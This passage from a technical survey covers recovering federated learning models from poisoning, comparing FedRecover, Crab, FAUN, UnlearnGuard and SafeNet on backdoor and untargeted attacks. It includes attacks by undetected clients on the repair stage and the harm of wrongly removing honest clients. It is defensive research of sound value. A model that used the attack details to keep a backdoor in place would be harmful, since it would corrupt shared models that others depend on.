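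The server can work out the curvature without knowing B's formula, using a round in which B computed an exact update. Suppose that in such a round the replayed model was at 1.0 with a gradient of −4.0, and the original model was at 1.5 with a gradient of −3.0. The gradients differ by −1.0 and the models by −0.5, so the curvature is −1.0 / −0.5 = 2.

For a model with a million parameters, the curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. The optimisation algorithm L-BFGS avoids building it by using a few recent pairs of model and gradient differences (two in these experiments) to approximate the product of the matrix and $\hat w_t - \bar w_t$ directly. FedRecover does this separately for each client. Cao and colleagues found that using a single estimate for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the repaired model close to random guessing.

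### How well FedRecover works

With these settings, each client computes exact updates in at least 20 + 5 + 197 = 222 of the 2,000 rounds, which saves it up to 89% of the work. The table shows repairs after a backdoor attack on MNIST by 20 of 100 clients. The trimmed mean is an aggregation rule that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

| Aggregation rule | Test error, exact rounds only | Test error, FedRecover | Attack success, FedRecover |
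|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52% | 6% | 0% |
| Median | 68% | 10% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 61% | 9% | 1% |

The second column gives the results for a version that skips the estimated rounds. Its high error shows that most of the model's recovery comes from the estimates.

The low attack success under the median and the trimmed mean is less informative about repair. In Wang and colleagues' similar MNIST test, the backdoor worked only 1% of the time under those rules even before repair, compared with 99% under plain averaging. A better test of repair under the trimmed mean used 40 malicious clients, whose backdoor worked every time before repair. FedRecover and full retraining both cut its success to 1%, with a test error of 7%.

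The method needs exact updates from clients to repair the model accurately. After an untargeted attack on MNIST, the test error was 7% with the full method, 26% without the check for large entries, and 37% without the exact updates every tenth round. Large estimates were more common after this attack when the data was more uneven, so the server had to request exact updates more often.

A theorem limits how far FedRecover can end up from full retraining. Let $M$ be the largest error in any estimated update, and suppose every client's loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. Write $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\kappa$ for $\sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}$, which is below 1. If both runs start from the same model, the distance between them after $t$ rounds is at most

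$$\eta M\,\bigl(1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots + \kappa^{t-1}\bigr)$$

Each round can add an error of up to $\eta M$, and every later round shrinks that error by the factor $\kappa$. For a small learning rate, the total error never exceeds about $2M/\mu$. For example, if $M$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.5, the two models stay within about 0.04 of each other. The theorem also assumes plain averaging, no check for large entries and a complete list of malicious clients. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

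FedRecover shifts the burden from clients to the server. The server stored up to 200 gigabytes in the experiments, and Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image model. FedRecover would need more than the record FLForensics uses for tracing, which covers only one round in ten. *PDLRecover* (2025) also argues that keeping every client's updates exposes them to a curious server.

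Departed clients complicate the repair because the server can't get exact updates from them. Cao and colleagues suggest treating them like malicious clients and rebuilding the model without them. This suits a client that wants its data forgotten, but the other clients lose a contribution they may have wanted to keep.

### Crab keeps less and starts later

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, present Crab, a method that stores only about 42% of all updates. It keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most and, within those rounds, the updates from the 70% of clients that best matched the combined update.

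Once the investigator has named the malicious clients, the server adds up their influence over the stored rounds. It restarts from the latest saved model at which this total is at most 30% of the honest clients' total. Suppose the malicious totals after each of three stored rounds are 1, 2 and 5, and the honest totals are 10, 12 and 14. The limits on the malicious totals are then 3, 3.6 and 4.2, so the server restarts from the second model.

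The remaining clients then compute new updates. The server keeps each new update's direction but rescales it to the length of the corresponding stored update. For example, if the new update is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the stored update has length 2, the server uses (1.2, 1.6). In the experiments, which used 20 clients and 40 original rounds, this process takes at most 24 rounds.

A backdoor attack by half the clients cut accuracy on MNIST to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for full retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 10%, roughly the share of test images that have the target label, so the backdoor had almost no effect after the repair.

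Crab's selective storage may disadvantage unusual honest clients. The rare-disease hospital's updates would often match the combined update poorly, so the server might discard many of them. Only clients with a stored update contribute to the corresponding repair round, so the repaired model could learn less from that hospital than the original did.

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's parameters and those of a retrained model. But the proof assumes that retraining starts from the same saved model as Crab, so it doesn't cover any poison already in that model. They calculate the limit by adding the farthest distances the two models could move from that starting point. The limit therefore generally grows with the number of rounds, and it doesn't show that the models move in the same direction or that the backdoor is gone.

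### Removing the influence with adversarial updates

FAUN, the method Zhao, Li and colleagues present in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), starts from the finished, poisoned model. It needs only each removed client's last ten updates and a small clean dataset held by the server. The server averages the client's ten updates, then adjusts the average slightly to make it as harmful as possible on the clean data. It then reverses the adjusted update, which is meant to remove the client's influence. The server does this for ten rounds while also applying new updates from the remaining clients, then continues ordinary training for 40 rounds.

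The table shows Zhao and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, with six malicious clients out of 20. FAUN ran for 50 rounds and full retraining for 200.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success | Time, backdoor repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 s |
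| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 s |

On CIFAR-10, FAUN cut a backdoor's success from 88.2% to 1.3%, with accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of full retraining.

FedRecover does worse here than in Cao and colleagues' original tests. One likely reason is that its formula describes a single gradient step, but clients here made five passes over their data in each round. In the original tests, they trained on one small batch per round. FedRecover also took longer than full retraining, and Jiang and colleagues likewise found it slower per round. It may still be worthwhile for phones because it reduces their computation and communication, but a consortium of well-equipped hospitals might as well retrain.

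FAUN's published formulas need checking against its code. In the formulas, updates are gradients, which the server subtracts during training, but the repair step also subtracts the exaggerated update. As printed, the repair step therefore repeats the harmful step instead of reversing it, and moves the model towards the point where its loss on the clean data is highest.

The short record is another weakness. If a client attacked early and then trained honestly for the last ten rounds, those updates would contain little information about the attack. If the investigator mistakenly identified an honest client as malicious, FAUN would push the model away from what it had learned from that client. Zhao and colleagues don't test the method on misidentified clients.

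### Attacks on the repair itself

Any attacker the investigator missed takes part in the repair. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover after an untargeted attack in which the investigator missed up to half of the malicious clients. Its test error nearly matched that of full retraining with the same clients, except under plain averaging when the investigator had missed at least 40% of the malicious clients.

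The paper's explanation is that attackers missed by detection can send new poisoned updates only in the few rounds when clients send exact updates. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the other rounds the server estimates those attackers' updates from stored ones that are already poisoned. The median and the trimmed mean probably helped by limiting the influence of the few remaining attackers.

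Wang and colleagues designed an attack on the repair stage, in which malicious clients that the server missed try to keep the new model close to the poisoned one. They report that it defeats existing repair methods on MNIST. The test was severe because 16 of the 80 clients left after the server removed 20 were attackers.

Wang and colleagues' defence, UnlearnGuard, compares each estimated update with the client's recent stored updates. If they differ too much, the server requests an exact update from the client. Wang and colleagues report that this withstands the attack, but their theorem assumes that the investigator found every malicious client, which would leave no one to attack the repair. One version of the check is meant to reject estimates that point in the wrong direction, but as printed it would accept an estimate pointing the opposite way to all the stored updates.

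### SafeNet drops a vote

FedRecover, Crab and FAUN all need individual client updates, which MPC training doesn't produce. SafeNet, an MPC framework by Chaudhari and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the owners' contributions separate. Each owner trains its own model and secret-shares it with the servers, which classify an input by running every model and taking a majority vote.

Each model has a secret bit, and the servers multiply its vote by that bit. They set the bit to 0 for models that score poorly on a validation set pooled from all the owners. The servers could also remove a model later without retraining by changing its bit to 0. They should then repeat the accuracy check without the removed owner's validation data, which may have affected which models passed. This works even if some owners have left, because the servers already hold their models.

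The loss in accuracy depends on how much the owners gain from pooling data. On CIFAR-10, with ten owners and a shared pretrained model, a single owner's model was 54.0% accurate, the ensemble 62.8%, and a model fine-tuned on the combined data 65%. Voting also takes longer. One secure prediction on Fashion-MNIST took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, though voting took only 1.6 times as long when the owners shared all but the last layer.

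A poisoned member can change the result only when the vote is close. Suppose $m$ owners take part, and each honest model is wrong with a probability of at most $p$, independently of the others. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the ensemble usually classifies correctly if the number of poisoned owners is below

$$\frac{m(1 - 2p)}{2(1 - p)}$$

With ten owners and $p$ = 0.3, the limit is 2.9, so the ensemble tolerates two poisoned owners. With the same $p$ and only five owners, it tolerates one. At an error rate of 46%, about that of the single-owner CIFAR-10 models, the guarantee covers no poisoned owners even in a group of ten.

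SafeNet handles uneven data less well than joint training does. In the rare-disease example, nine poorly trained models could outvote the only one that recognises the disease. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as data became more uneven. They suggest that owners first check the ensemble on the validation set and switch to ordinary MPC training if it performs poorly. But overall accuracy might be high even if the ensemble fails on one rare disease.

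### When the investigator names the wrong clients

Retraining can weaken an attack even when some attackers go undetected. In an edge-attack test on CIFAR-10, FLForensics caught 18 attackers and missed two. Retraining without those 18 cut attack success from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%, with the two missed attackers still included.

The two missed attackers were only 2.4% of the remaining clients, whereas attackers originally made up 20%. They may not be responsible for all of the remaining 5.6%, because the edge attack uses unusual images that a clean model might also misclassify. Retraining without all 20 attackers would show how much of the 5.6% is due to the two that were missed. The small gain in accuracy could be a chance difference between training runs.

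Errors matter much more in a small group. Suppose five hospitals hold equal amounts of data and A is the only attacker.

| Hospitals removed | Original data kept | A's share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B, by mistake | 80% | 25% |
| A and B | 60% | 0% |

Removing B by mistake loses a fifth of the data and gives the attacker more weight. In a group of 100 clients with 20 attackers, removing one honest client would raise the attackers' share only from 20% to 20.2%.

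Cao and colleagues also tested FedRecover when up to half of the honest clients were wrongly accused and removed, and it again matched full retraining. Because the retrained model had lost the same clients, this comparison shows that FedRecover adds little further damage but doesn't measure the harm from losing honest clients. MNIST is also an easy test, because many clients hold examples of every digit.

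Wrongly removing the rare-disease hospital would take away nearly all the cases of that disease, which make up less than 1% of the consortium's 50,000 scans. If new patients have the same mix of conditions, a model that missed every case of the disease would lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy, so the repair could look successful. A consortium should therefore check the repaired model's accuracy on each condition before using it.

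### Does a successful repair confirm the accusation?

If the fault disappears after the investigator removes one hospital and retrains the model, this is equivalent to a leave-one-party-out test and has the same weaknesses. If the fault remains, the hospital may still be responsible, since an accomplice may have the same poisoned data.

Other repairs are weaker evidence of who caused the fault, because some can work without identifying a malicious client. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned MNIST model on clean data. With about 1,000 images that resembled the clients' data, this repaired the model about as well as FedRecover. FAUN follows its removal step with 40 rounds of ordinary training, which could weaken a backdoor whichever client the investigator had named. As a control, the investigator could repeat the repair on the original poisoned model but name a different client.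 If the fault disappears again, the first repair is weak evidence of who caused it.

When the investigator removes several clients together, a successful repair shows only that the group included enough of the malicious clients. The FLForensics repair might have worked just as well if two honest clients had also been removed. To check each client, the investigator could restore one at a time and repeat the training. If the fault returns when hospital A is restored, A's contribution was enough to cause it in that run. This test also works when A and B hold the same poisoned data, because B is still excluded while A is tested.

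FedRecover could make such checks practical. If each check took 222 rounds of exact updates, nine checks would take the clients about as much work as one full retraining. The restored client would know it was under suspicion and might behave honestly when asked for exact updates, but in the other rounds the server would estimate its updates from the ones it sent originally. Cao and colleagues did not test FedRecover for this purpose, so an investigator would first need to try it on simulated attacks with known culprits.
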